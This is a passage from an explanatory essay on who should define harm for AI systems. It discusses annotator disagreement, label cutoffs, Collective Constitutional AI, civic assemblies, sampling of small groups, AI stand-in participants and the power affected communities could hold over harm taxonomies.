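Some disagreement comes from the form that annotators fill in. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that an annotator may consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to pick one. They suggest letting annotators tick every answer they find reasonable. This can affect which AI judge a company chooses when it checks judges against people's labels. In a test with toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

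Developers still can't tell from a longer list of options why people disagree. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to discuss their judgements. They took the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a thick description explains that it was a signal to a friend.

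Thirty-seven people took part, 11 from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India. Each participant first wrote prompts about their own culture and commented alone on the pictures an AI model produced from those prompts. They then met for group workshops of about four hours, in person in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and online in India. The researchers, all from Google, deliberately didn't define a "good" representation.

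Participants judged the pictures in five ways, which Qadri and colleagues call incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation. Only incorrectness came close to having a right answer. For example, Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has one shape, and a picture either shows it or doesn't. Recognising other faults depended on knowing how people live. One Indian participant objected to a picture of people boating at a Sikh temple, where nobody would do that. A Pakistani participant complained that all the men had beards, which matched a Western stereotype, although many Pakistani men don't have one. A single score for accuracy would have hidden these differences.

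The discussions also showed why people disagreed. In Pakistan, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes because most women there wear them. Another replied that one of the four pictures could show a woman from "a modern society". That suggestion might satisfy both sides, because an image generator can easily vary its pictures, but it wouldn't have fitted a form asking whether each picture was acceptable. Participants also learned from each other. People from two regions celebrated the festival of Nauroz quite differently, and a third participant had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

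Qadri and colleagues say that discussion can change people's judgements or confirm them, but they don't report how many participants changed their minds. Some debates ended without agreement. The study was about how pictures portray cultures, and only some of the faults that participants found would count as harm. The researchers don't claim that their findings apply elsewhere, and they leave open how developers should use such results. They also say that the method takes time and is hard to scale up. If each group of ten people discussed twenty pictures in four hours, covering 525 pictures would take 27 groups and 1,080 hours of participants' time.

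Discussion can also hide disagreement, for instance if a confident speaker persuades the others to keep quiet. Qadri and colleagues guarded against this by collecting individual comments first. Munir and colleagues still see discussion as valuable in difficult cases. They cite research from conflict zones in which annotators' disagreement about hate speech reached 71%. Local experts had to discuss the context before they could resolve it.

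### When the answer has to be yes or no

A filter must either block a sentence or allow it, so however disagreement is preserved, someone still has to decide which to do before the chatbot can answer the wheelchair user.

| Method | Result for the "inspiration" answer | Cost when the decision must be yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | It is quick and cheap, but 30 people's objections disappear |
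| Adjudication | Whatever the adjudicator thinks | One person's view decides every close case |
| Label distribution | 30% harmful | Many more annotators, and someone must choose a cutoff |
| Scores by group | 72% and 16% harmful | Someone must choose the groups and decide how much each one counts |
| Chosen jury | Depends on the seats | Someone must assign the seats and defend the choice |
| Thick evaluation | Reasons, and perhaps a better answer | Hours of discussion, which may end without agreement |

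Guerdan and colleagues call the cutoff a "policy determination", meaning that somebody has to choose it and can't find it in the data. One well-known dataset of toxic comments uses 50%, which involves an assumption about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an answer would harm a share p of users and be useful to the rest. If each harmed user loses H and each user who misses a useful answer loses L, blocking does less damage when pH > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + H). A cutoff of 50% is right only if H and L are equal. If the harm is three times as bad as missing the answer, the cutoff should be 25%, and the compliment to the wheelchair user should be blocked. If the harm is a serious burn, even a 1% cutoff might be too high.

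This calculation clarifies the choice but doesn't settle it, because people will also disagree about H and L. A wheelchair user who has heard the same compliment every week for thirty years may set H much higher than someone who started using a wheelchair last spring.

Decisions about whole models can take more account of disagreement than decisions about single answers. A company deciding whether to release a model could consider DisaBench's full range, from 12.8% to 40%, and investigate the disputed answers first. It could also report pity separately from physical harm, because annotators' level of agreement differs greatly between the two.

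Keeping the original labels would help most and takes almost no extra work. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reviewers settled the cases left unresolved after annotation, but the researchers stored these final labels separately and left each annotator's own labels unchanged. If such records are available, a developer who disagrees with the reviewers can apply a different rule to the original labels without having the answers relabelled. Publishing the records is harder for a benchmark like DisaBench, because the paper names at least two of the four annotators and their labels could reveal much about their disabilities. A larger group of annotators would make it easier to publish the labels without exposing anyone.

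## Does a representative sample of the public do better?

When a company picks its own workshop participants, critics can always accuse it of picking agreeable ones. Choosing people by lot is an old way to avoid this, and AI developers and local governments have recently tried it with surveys and civic assemblies. In a survey, a thousand or more people answer questions alone. In a civic assembly, a few dozen members vote on recommendations, much as in the citizen panels that Brown studied. Organizers of both usually add quotas for traits such as age and gender, because most people ignore an invitation and those who accept aren't typical.

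### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The company's own list drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that runs public consultations about AI, asked members of the public to write another list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

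A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its tools didn't track. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, and participants contributed 1,127. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", 275 statements remained.

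Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other supported would score 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85), while one with 99% and 60% would score 0.59. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. Every statement in the public's version scored at least 0.723.

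About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on it showed less bias than a model trained on Anthropic's version in all nine categories of a standard test for stereotypes, and did equally well at language and maths. But its answers to opinion-poll questions were two to three percentage points further than the other model's from the views of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused more often to give an opinion, which is consistent with the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

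The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

Participants only partly defined harm. They wrote rules of conduct, such as that an AI should never sexually harass users, but the researchers measured bias and harmlessness with existing tests. The sample also left out some of the people a chatbot might harm. After a trial run produced poor data, the researchers screened out anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. That probably improved the statements, but someone who has never heard of generative AI can still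 lose a flat because of tenant-screening software.

Other critics focus on how the project combined people's votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, such as a proof that a group of a given size will get a given share of the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, because the winning principles govern the model even for users who rejected them.

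The multiplication rule answers the second objection for large groups, but it does little for small ones. Suppose ten of the participants belonged to a small religious community. Nobody had to vote on all 275 statements, and participants cast 38,252 votes in total, an average of at most 139 per statement. The ten would therefore have cast one or two votes on a typical statement. Even if all ten had belonged to the same opinion group of 500 and voted against the same statement, they would have lowered that group's support for it by only two percentage points.

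### What developers did next

OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

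OpenAI's researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with participants, that it chose the prompts itself, and that all participants had to read English. The project also focused on preferences participants shared. Where they disagreed, the company accepted that no single default would satisfy everyone and left the problem to future research. OpenAI was still investing in the approach in March 2026, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

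An earlier pilot came closer to a harm taxonomy. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how CIP and OpenAI asked the US public in June 2023 which AI risks concerned it most, and planned to use the ranked list in tests and in decisions about releasing models. A ranked list suits a company with a limited testing budget, but a risk that concerns few people will rank near the bottom, however badly it affects them.

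In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya et al., 2024), members of the public agreed on objectives for how a chatbot should answer questions related to mental health, and mental health experts turned these into rules for scoring answers. At least 96% of the US public supported the objectives. As in DisaBench, agreement on the aim did not determine which answers met it. The experts decided that when they wrote the rules.

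The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has since moved in two directions. The first is to consult more people. During 2025 it held seven rounds of Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. If those people had been spread evenly across rounds and countries, each round would have included about twelve from each country, as many as in the invented workshop of wheelchair users. A sample this size is enough to describe opinion across the world, but not to say much about opinion in Kenya, let alone among blind people in Kenya.

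The other approach is to draw on local knowledge. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes Samiksha, an evaluation the Project built with Microsoft Research and Karya, which has a large network of Indian data workers. The team interviewed Indian civil society organisations about the questions people in their fields might ask a chatbot. Data workers then expanded these into more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and made over 100,000 judgements of the answers.

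In one of CIP's examples, a woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want him to go to prison, but asks how she can be safe. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the 2005 law on domestic violence. A helpline counsellor would know that she could ring a confidential number, or ask a court for an order that protects her without jailing him. A random sample of a thousand Indians might well not include anyone who knew both. Samiksha therefore selected participants for their knowledge rather than at random, although the project team still wrote the criteria for judging answers (clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness).

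### The Snohomish assembly

In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held a civic assembly on how the county government should use AI. The organisers posted 15,000 letters to randomly chosen addresses. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. They chose members from the people who replied so that the group resembled the county's population, and paid each member $500 for three weekends.

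Accounts differ on how many took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents started work on 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the same number. But a local radio report, KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), gives 29. The voting fits the lower figure, because one recommendation failed with 79% support when it needed 80%. That would be 23 of 29 votes, whereas no number of votes out of 40 comes to 79%.

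The assembly advised on how AI should be used but did not define harm. It passed 35 recommendations, including that county staff should disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails and that people should always make the final decisions. Members came closest to defining harm when one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others argued for 5%. They also recommended an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One member wanted this board to classify each system by risk, which would leave the board to define much of what counts as harm.

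By several standards the assembly worked well. People who wanted to stop the county using AI talked for three weekends with people who used it every day, and KNKX found members on both sides who had changed their minds. But the members didn't control the agenda. One of them, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the subject in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

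If an assembly like this had to write a harm taxonomy under the same 80% threshold, any six of its 29 members could keep a harm off the list. Even an assembly that mirrored its community perfectly would leave out the joke from the earlier example, which 80% of the religious minority but only 26% of the whole community considered harmful. High thresholds produce recommendations that nearly everybody can accept, which is useful for a county council, but a harm that mostly affects a minority will seldom get 80% of the vote.

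Assemblies may become more common. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants them at the centre of international AI governance, and in September 2026 it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold one.

### Ten people in a thousand

A survey of 1,000 people can estimate the views of a whole population fairly precisely, but not those of a small group within it. The usual margin of error, which should contain the true figure 95% of the time, is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for a random sample of n people, or about three percentage points for 1,000 people. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the sample will include about ten of its members, and the margin for that group alone will be up to 31 points.

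| Members of the group in the sample | Margin of error | If half of them call an answer harmful, the true share is probably between |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 19% and 81% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 40% and 60% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 45% and 55% |

With ten people, a company can't tell whether the group mostly accepts an answer or mostly objects to it, and the formula is only approximate for so few. Surveying an extra 400 members of the group cuts the margin of error to about five points. But to find them by random sampling, the company would have to contact 40,000 people, and shortcuts such as asking a charity for its mailing list bring back the problems of recruiting through organisations.

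A very large survey avoids some of this. For its Public Record, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, enough to include about 520 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. But the survey was about attitudes to AI in general. Showing the thousands of answers in a benchmark to that many people would be very expensive.

An alternative is to weight the responses so that each of the ten people counts as forty. This can correct the average for the whole population, but it adds no information about the group, because the 400 weighted opinions still come from ten people. If none of the ten is both deaf and an immigrant, for example, weighting can't show what deaf immigrants think. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) make the same point about datasets in *Representation in AI Evaluations*. They write that giving a small group's examples more weight in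 effect copies them, and they compare this to tokenism.

Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The smallest state sample in Anthropic's survey was 232 people, in Alaska. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6.4 points, but the largest margin Anthropic reports for any state is 9.1 points. Weighting probably accounts for much of the difference.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared three ways of using people's ratings to train a model. The ratings came from 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM, the international dataset discussed earlier. A lottery with quotas picked a panel of 145 of them to match American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education, and the researchers trained one model on the panel's ratings. They trained a second on everybody's ratings,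 weighted by each person's chance of selection, and a third on everybody's ratings without weights. An AI judge ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the constitution that Huang and colleagues' participants had written. The panel's model beat the unweighted one 62% of the time, while the weighted model beat it only 52% of the time.

This is some evidence for selecting people by lottery, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers drew only one panel. Their proof shows that weighting targets the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so this one may have done better partly by luck. Only 56 of its 145 members were based in the United States. A widowed Catholic in Manchester could help to fill the American quotas for widows and Catholics, so matching on seven traits may guarantee little. Because the judge measured agreement with principles that had broad support,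 the experiment couldn't show whether small groups fared any better.

Better sampling also can't settle how much a small group's view should count. If everyone in a group that makes up 1% of the public finds an answer harmful and nobody else does, a perfectly accurate survey will show that 1% of the public finds it harmful.

### Hate speech in Portuguese

Bergman and colleagues argue that a good test shouldn't mirror the population. Their example is a model meant to detect hate speech in Portuguese wherever people speak it. If its makers collect test posts at random from the internet, most will come from Brazil, which has about twenty times as many people as Portugal. The model could then score well and still fail in Angola or Mozambique. The word *bicha* means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so a model that has learned only one country's usage will make mistakes in the other.

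Bergman and colleagues propose "subject-domain representation". The test's makers first decide which groups it has to cover. These are above all the people whose words or situations the model will process, who are often not its users. The makers then learn from experts and the groups themselves what hate speech looks like in each group, and collect enough examples to cover that variety. In a hypothetical example, if Portugal had ten times as many hateful expressions as Brazil, the test would need about ten times as many examples from Portugal, despite its smaller population.

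Suppose people use 1,000 expressions in Portugal and 100 in Brazil. A test with one example of each would have 1,100 items. If its makers instead chose 1,100 items in proportion to the two countries' populations, only about 52 would come from Portugal, and the test would miss at least 94% of the expressions used there.

This approach uses a test to search for failures, not to poll people. Few benchmark makers seem to follow Bergman and colleagues' recommendation. Bergman's team sampled 32 papers from a leading conference's 2022 datasets and benchmarks track and found only three in which the researchers explicitly considered groups of people when building the dataset.

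Under this approach, the makers still decide which groups matter, as Bergman and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that people in each group broadly agree on what is hateful. If half the gay men in São Paulo have reclaimed *bicha* as a joke among friends and the other half can't bear to hear it, collecting more examples won't show whether a filter should remove it.

### Who gave them the authority?

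Even if a random group had reached a sensible definition of harm, people outside it could ask why they should accept it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly chosen by lot starts out representative of the public, but its members then spend days learning and arguing, and some change their minds. Assemblies are meant to have this effect, but it leaves the members' views unrepresentative of those of people who didn't take part. If the assembly's decision were binding, everyone else would have to defer to it blindly, because they cannot vote the members in or out and have no particular reason to think that the members share their values.

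Hillary Moralez, a member of the Snohomish assembly, told KNKX that she arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that this wasn't an option. Her neighbours who still want to stop everything haven't heard the experts or met the software engineer who uses AI every day. On Lafont's view, the assembly should try to persuade them, not simply replace their conclusions with its own. Lafont does see uses for such assemblies, such as challenging a decision or warning the public about an issue it has neglected.

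In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends choosing decision-makers by lottery. She argues that in a large society some people must decide for others, and that elections favour the rich, the confident and the well connected. A lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve, and frequent rotation keeps any group from holding power for long. Citizens needn't authorise each member, because they can authorise the system as a whole, for instance in a referendum. Those who aren't selected can still send it proposals.

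Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that a varied group can solve problems better than a smaller group of experts because its members think in different ways. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions later work suggesting that this advantage shrinks as problems become larger and more complex.

Landemore's defence works better for a county than for a company. Snohomish's elected council passed a resolution supporting the assembly and kept the final decision, so voters who dislike the outcome can vote the council out. *Living constitutions* (2026) similarly argues that AI models that states develop for their own public can claim a democratic legitimacy that commercial models can't. Nobody has authorised a chatbot company to hold a lottery on the public's behalf, and if it sells its product in 100 countries, it isn't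 clear who should be in the draw. Giving each person an equal chance of selection also means that a group making up 1% of the public gets, on average, 1% of the seats. In an assembly of 29, that group has about a 75% chance of getting none (0.99²⁹).

In *Discursive Representation* (2008), John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer propose avoiding the arithmetic problem by representing discourses instead of persons. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue. For example, some people think of deafness as a culture with its own language, some as a medical condition, and some mainly as a problem of bad captions and missing interpreters. Researchers can identify discourses by asking people to sort statements by how much they agree with them and analysing the results. They then choose a few people who express each discourse most clearly to meet in a "chamber of discourses".

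A chamber of six could include two people for each of these three discourses, even if only 3% of deaf people held one of them. This suits the search for a pluralistic definition of harm, because an account of harm needn't be popular to be considered. It would also have prevented the case where twelve deaf people happen to think alike. However, researchers decide where one discourse ends and the next begins, and the people they choose aren't accountable to anyone. A chamber also can't show how many people agree with each view, so researchers need a survey as well if those numbers matter.

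Collective Constitutional AI used Polis to identify two groups with different outlooks, then used those groups to find statements that both would accept. The researchers could instead have written a constitution for each group. Similarly, a benchmark could report how harmful an answer is under each of several definitions of harm.

### AI stand-ins

Since real people are expensive to recruit, some researchers and companies have proposed simulating them. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI models, three of them commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a reason, eight mentioned cost, and eight argued that simulated people could make data more diverse. The diversity argument matters most here, because a company could then simulate 400 members of a group that makes up 1% of the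 public in an afternoon. One of the 16 was the paper that introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model, instead of people, judges which answers are harmful, so a model interprets the constitution even when the public writes it.

Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with simulations conflicts with the reasons for involving people, which are to represent their interests, give them some power over the technology, and help researchers understand them through direct contact. Even a model that predicted a deaf woman's every answer would give her no power over the technology, and she couldn't use it to object, bargain or withdraw.

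Accuracy is also hard to check for small groups, where it matters most. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes an effort to compare "digital twins", models that imitate particular groups, with what real people said in the Global Dialogues. This is a sensible test for large groups, but if a group has only ten members in the data, their answers are too few to show whether the twin is accurate. If a company surveyed 400 more members, it would no longer need the twin.

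In November 2026, Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested "pluralistic agents", a less drastic idea than replacing participants. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In the main experiment, 746 Americans, recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, helped to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves; in another, an agent spoke for them; and in the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

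Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10, giving an average of 7.6 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to the agent and 6.1 to the single model. The study's headline figure, that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion, comes from a longer questionnaire. On the 1-to-10 scale, they closed a little over half of it. Fairness ratings for agents and direct discussion didn't differ significantly. One participant felt that the agent had represented their priorities accurately, and another felt that it had been "steamrolled".

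These results are encouraging for people who would otherwise have no part in a decision, but they measure how participants felt about a process. No participant discussed anything with another person or had to define a harm. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, participants split evenly.

Two further experiments replaced the participants with simulated people, and the results raise doubts about using agents to define harm. In nearly 6,000 discussions, an agent had more influence if the person it represented told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Influence also depended on the underlying model, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most. A community might therefore have less influence if its members don't give such instructions or can afford only a weaker model. Four in five of the human participants were at least moderately worried that somebody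 could manipulate such a system.

In the other experiment, agents held 1,000 discussions to draft a written policy, and every discussion ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to produce disagreement. A definition of harm is also a written policy, and hundreds of real people seldom agree on one so quickly. Companies that relied on such agents might conclude that a community has no disagreements about harm, when in fact the agents failed to reproduce them.

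Building an agent also requires interviewing the person it represents. No developer has ever contacted the deaf cleaner who left school at 16, so an agent can't represent her views until someone finds and interviews her.

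## What power would affected people need over the definition of harm?

A developer could find the deaf cleaner, pay her for an afternoon, write down everything she says, and still leave all of it out of its harm taxonomy. Some writers therefore think that better recruitment and sampling are not enough, and that affected people need power over the result. They disagree about which power matters most: the power to set the question or refuse the system, to revise a definition after its release, to own the data and the model, or to act through law and elected government.

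Particular people have to use whatever power a community gets, so the problem of representation comes back. If the company gives a veto to the deaf professor, the cleaner may be no better off. It therefore matters whether, under each proposal, the people who gain power must answer to those they speak for, who might, for instance, be able to vote them out. If not, the power may go only to the few who already attend the workshops.

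### Who gains from a better picture?

Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) use an invented case in *Provocation* to ask what participants gain from a successful consultation. In it, Thuy, who campaigns to preserve Vietnamese culture, labels photographs of Vietnamese objects for a technology company. The company pays her once and keeps the data and the model. Its image generator gets better at portraying Vietnam.

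The company then charges for the improved model, so Thuy and her neighbours have to pay for something they helped to make, and people with poor internet connections may not be able to use it. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese people for advice can now generate its pictures instead. The more accurate model also makes it easier to impersonate Vietnamese people or make violent or sexual images of them. Thuy might benefit indirectly if millions of people see better pictures of Vietnam in advertisements, but Dalal and colleagues cite media research finding that visibility alone doesn't improve a group's material circumstances.

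Dalal and colleagues based the story on their own work with communities. It shows how a project might go wrong, but not how often that happens. If the company's definition of harm covers only inaccurate pictures, it will test the model and judge it a success without counting any of Thuy's losses. She could raise those losses only if the company let her discuss whether it should build the model, and on what terms.

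One source of power for contributors is that they can withhold data companies need. Dalal and colleagues suggest that researchers explain this to contributors before agreeing a fee. But if Thuy walks out alone, the company can hire another labeller. She needs others to walk out with her and somebody to negotiate for all of them.

### Setting the question and saying no

*Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (Data & Society, 2023) calls for communities to help formulate the problem a system should solve, and for developers to heed their refusal. In one of its examples, community members labelled badly organised records of police violence and turned them into a resource for holding the police to account. A police department would probably have used the same records to answer a different question. Gautam similarly sees participatory design as a way to resist the belief that AI is inevitable.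 In practice, most of the projects Delgado and colleagues reviewed consulted people about details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions.

Dalal and colleagues describe a real case in which queer scholars noticed that leading voice-cloning tools were worse at imitating gay speakers. A standard fairness test would count that gap as a fault to fix, but the scholars decided against building a better tool because people could use it to monitor or mock gay people.

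The scholars needed nobody's permission because they only declined to do the work themselves. A gay man who is losing his voice to illness and wants a clone that sounds like him can still ask someone else to build it. If the scholars had held a veto over all voice cloning, they would have been deciding for him too.

In *Beyond the Façade*, Van Geuns (2025) proposes public oversight boards with a legal right of veto, audits that can force an organisation to shut a system down, and a continuing role for communities throughout a system's life. He argues that companies can ignore advice and have disbanded ethics panels that became inconvenient. A veto would be harder to ignore, but a community can't use one directly. Board members have to use it for them, so whether it serves the community depends on how those members are appointed and who can remove them.

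The effect of a veto also depends on what it covers. A veto over a model's release can keep a harmful chatbot off the market. DisaBench's contributors in effect had a veto over the list of harms, and people with that kind of veto can exclude a harm that affects others.

Vetoes are also difficult to combine. Suppose each community has a 5% chance of objecting to a release, independently of the others. If three communities hold a veto, the chance that at least one blocks the release is 14% (1 − 0.95³). If twenty hold one, it is 64%. A veto therefore works better for a city deciding whether to buy one product than for a chatbot that people use all over the world.

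### Models with no particular public

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a "participatory ceiling" on communities' influence over general-purpose models. They reviewed how developers had taken public input on such models and judged those efforts by Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation, which range from consultation to ownership.

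The most common method, in which paid workers compare pairs of answers, was consultation in every respect. Public rule-writing, as in Collective Constitutional AI, went a little further because people could propose and discuss principles, but they had no say in whether the company built the model, what other data it used or where it sold the result. Red teaming also left the decisions to the developer's staff.

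Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. First, companies have little incentive to share control, because they answer to shareholders, deny liability for what customers do with their products, and risk public criticism if they work with advocacy groups. Second, people know most about particular situations, and this would limit their input even if a university or a government ran the model. A teacher can weigh the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom. But if a company asks her whether it matters more that a chatbot is respectful or that it conveys clear intentions, she has to imagine uses that nobody has described to her.

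Suresh and colleagues therefore propose moving much of the participation to a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and the finished products in one domain, such as clinical care or journalism. Nonprofits, local governments, advocacy organisations or unions would own each subfloor.

In their medical example, hospitals want software that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. A patient organisation in a mostly Black community collects recordings of African American Language and works with Black midwives to identify risks in maternity care. An organisation for Asian American immigrants collects recordings of other accents and identifies risks in mental health care. The two organisations pool their recordings to train a shared speech-recognition model and regularly check it for both sets of risks. Each hospital can rely on those checks and add its own, and local patients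 and staff decide whether to use the tool. This division of labour is sensible because a single clinic won't have enough recordings of every dialect and a global company won't have the midwives' knowledge of risks in maternity care.

In another example, a union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate payment for all its members' articles, which no reporter could do alone. In the third, on software that detects credit card fraud, hotlines and spot checks would supply evidence to working groups at the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which issues guidance to financial firms. All three cases are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field.

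These institutions differ in whom they answer to. Union members can vote their officers out, but freelancers who haven't joined can't. A patient organisation may have no voting members, and AI projects already recruit heavily through such organisations. Cardholders whose payments a bank wrongly blocks would depend on a council that exists to serve the industry.

Suresh and colleagues recognise several of these dangers. A large subfloor could concentrate power again, powerful organisations could use it for participation-washing, and it could become unclear which layer is responsible for a harm. They also leave open where one domain ends and the next begins. For example, an association of signers and an association of implant users could both claim to be the right owner for a domain called "deafness".

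In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about size. They identify three tensions between participation and commercial AI. Companies develop AI centrally, while participation happens in many places. Companies calculate who their public is, while communities identify themselves. And companies tend to value public input for its usefulness, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

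Young and colleagues think these tensions depend on circumstances that people could change. AI spread across the world because companies invested heavily in infrastructure, and participation would need the same kind of investment. If the money goes to bodies for particular domains, this is consistent with the idea of a ceiling, which comes from another paper Meg Young co-wrote. The money could pay for interpreters, travel and the staff who run an association's elections, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to do what the association decided.

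Young argues separately, in *Participatory AI*, that developers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm. These people don't represent everybody or claim to, but she worries that random samples dilute their concerns with the opinions of people who have less at stake. This is a good rule for finding harms, but it doesn't settle disputes among the people most at risk, such as the one between the two deaf women over implants.

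### Who can change the categories?

Participants can supply thousands of judgements without any say over the categories they use. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls one result of this "ontological flattening". An ontology is the set of things, categories and kinds of evidence that a system recognises. A street may be a place of work for one person, a refuge for another and a place of surveillance for a third. A model might store only the label "safe" for that street, and its users may then treat it as a neutral fact.

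All software simplifies, so Mushkani sets four conditions for calling it flattening:

1. The original idea is disputed or depends on its context.
2. The system turns it into one fixed category, measure or target.
3. The system loses the disagreement, uncertainty or context, or treats it as noise.
4. The people affected have no real standing to challenge or revise that choice.

Flattening differs from ordinary mislabelling because more careful annotation cannot fix it. If a tired annotator marks an insult as safe, a more careful one can correct the label. But if the form offers only "safe" and "harmful", even careful annotators cannot record what the two deaf women disagree about. Mushkani considers simplification acceptable when its makers limit its use, explain it, keep a record of dissent, and let people appeal or seek a revision.

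Mushkani illustrates the problem with three of his own projects on city streets and public spaces. In one, 30 community organisations took part over two years and produced 634 ideas about good public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as comfort and safety. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of pictures, and the majority votes became training targets for an image generator. Evaluators preferred the trained model's pictures more often than the original model's, but often preferred neither. A neutral answer can mean that a picture is ambiguous, that its strengths and weaknesses balance, or that people disagree, and a forced choice between two pictures hides all of these possibilities.

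Another project had 12 people rate 60 spots on 20 streets for inclusivity, then used a model trained on their ratings to score about 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging, which photographs show poorly, so the model could end up giving high scores to streets that merely look pleasant. If a city used such scores for planning, the 12 people's ratings would affect residents who had never heard of the project.

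Mushkani proposes a kind of audit called "Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance". The auditor asks whether affected people can contest the categories, whose knowledge counts as evidence, whether participants have decision rights, whether the results preserve disagreement, and who is responsible after release. The auditor marks each answer as documented, partly documented, absent or unknown. A company doesn't pass just by publishing its list of labels, because that doesn't show that anyone outside the company could change the list.

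The audit also distinguishes several kinds of authority. The table applies them to an invented case where a city plans to publish an AI-made map of "inclusive" streets.

| Kind of authority | What residents could do about the map |
|---|---|
| Consultation | Tell the city what they think of it |
| Co-design | Help to decide what "inclusive" covers |
| Delegated authority | Make one defined decision themselves, such as how detailed the map is |
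| Veto or pause | Stop publication under agreed conditions |
| Appeal | Object, and get an answer from a named official |
| Binding review | Prevent a decision until the city completes a set procedure |

An appeal is less drastic than a veto, but a resident can make one without having attended a workshop or claiming to speak for her street, so it avoids much of the problem of representation. Residents can also appeal after release, when people first discover many harms. But each person has to notice the problem and find time to object, and those who do will often be the same confident people who attend meetings.

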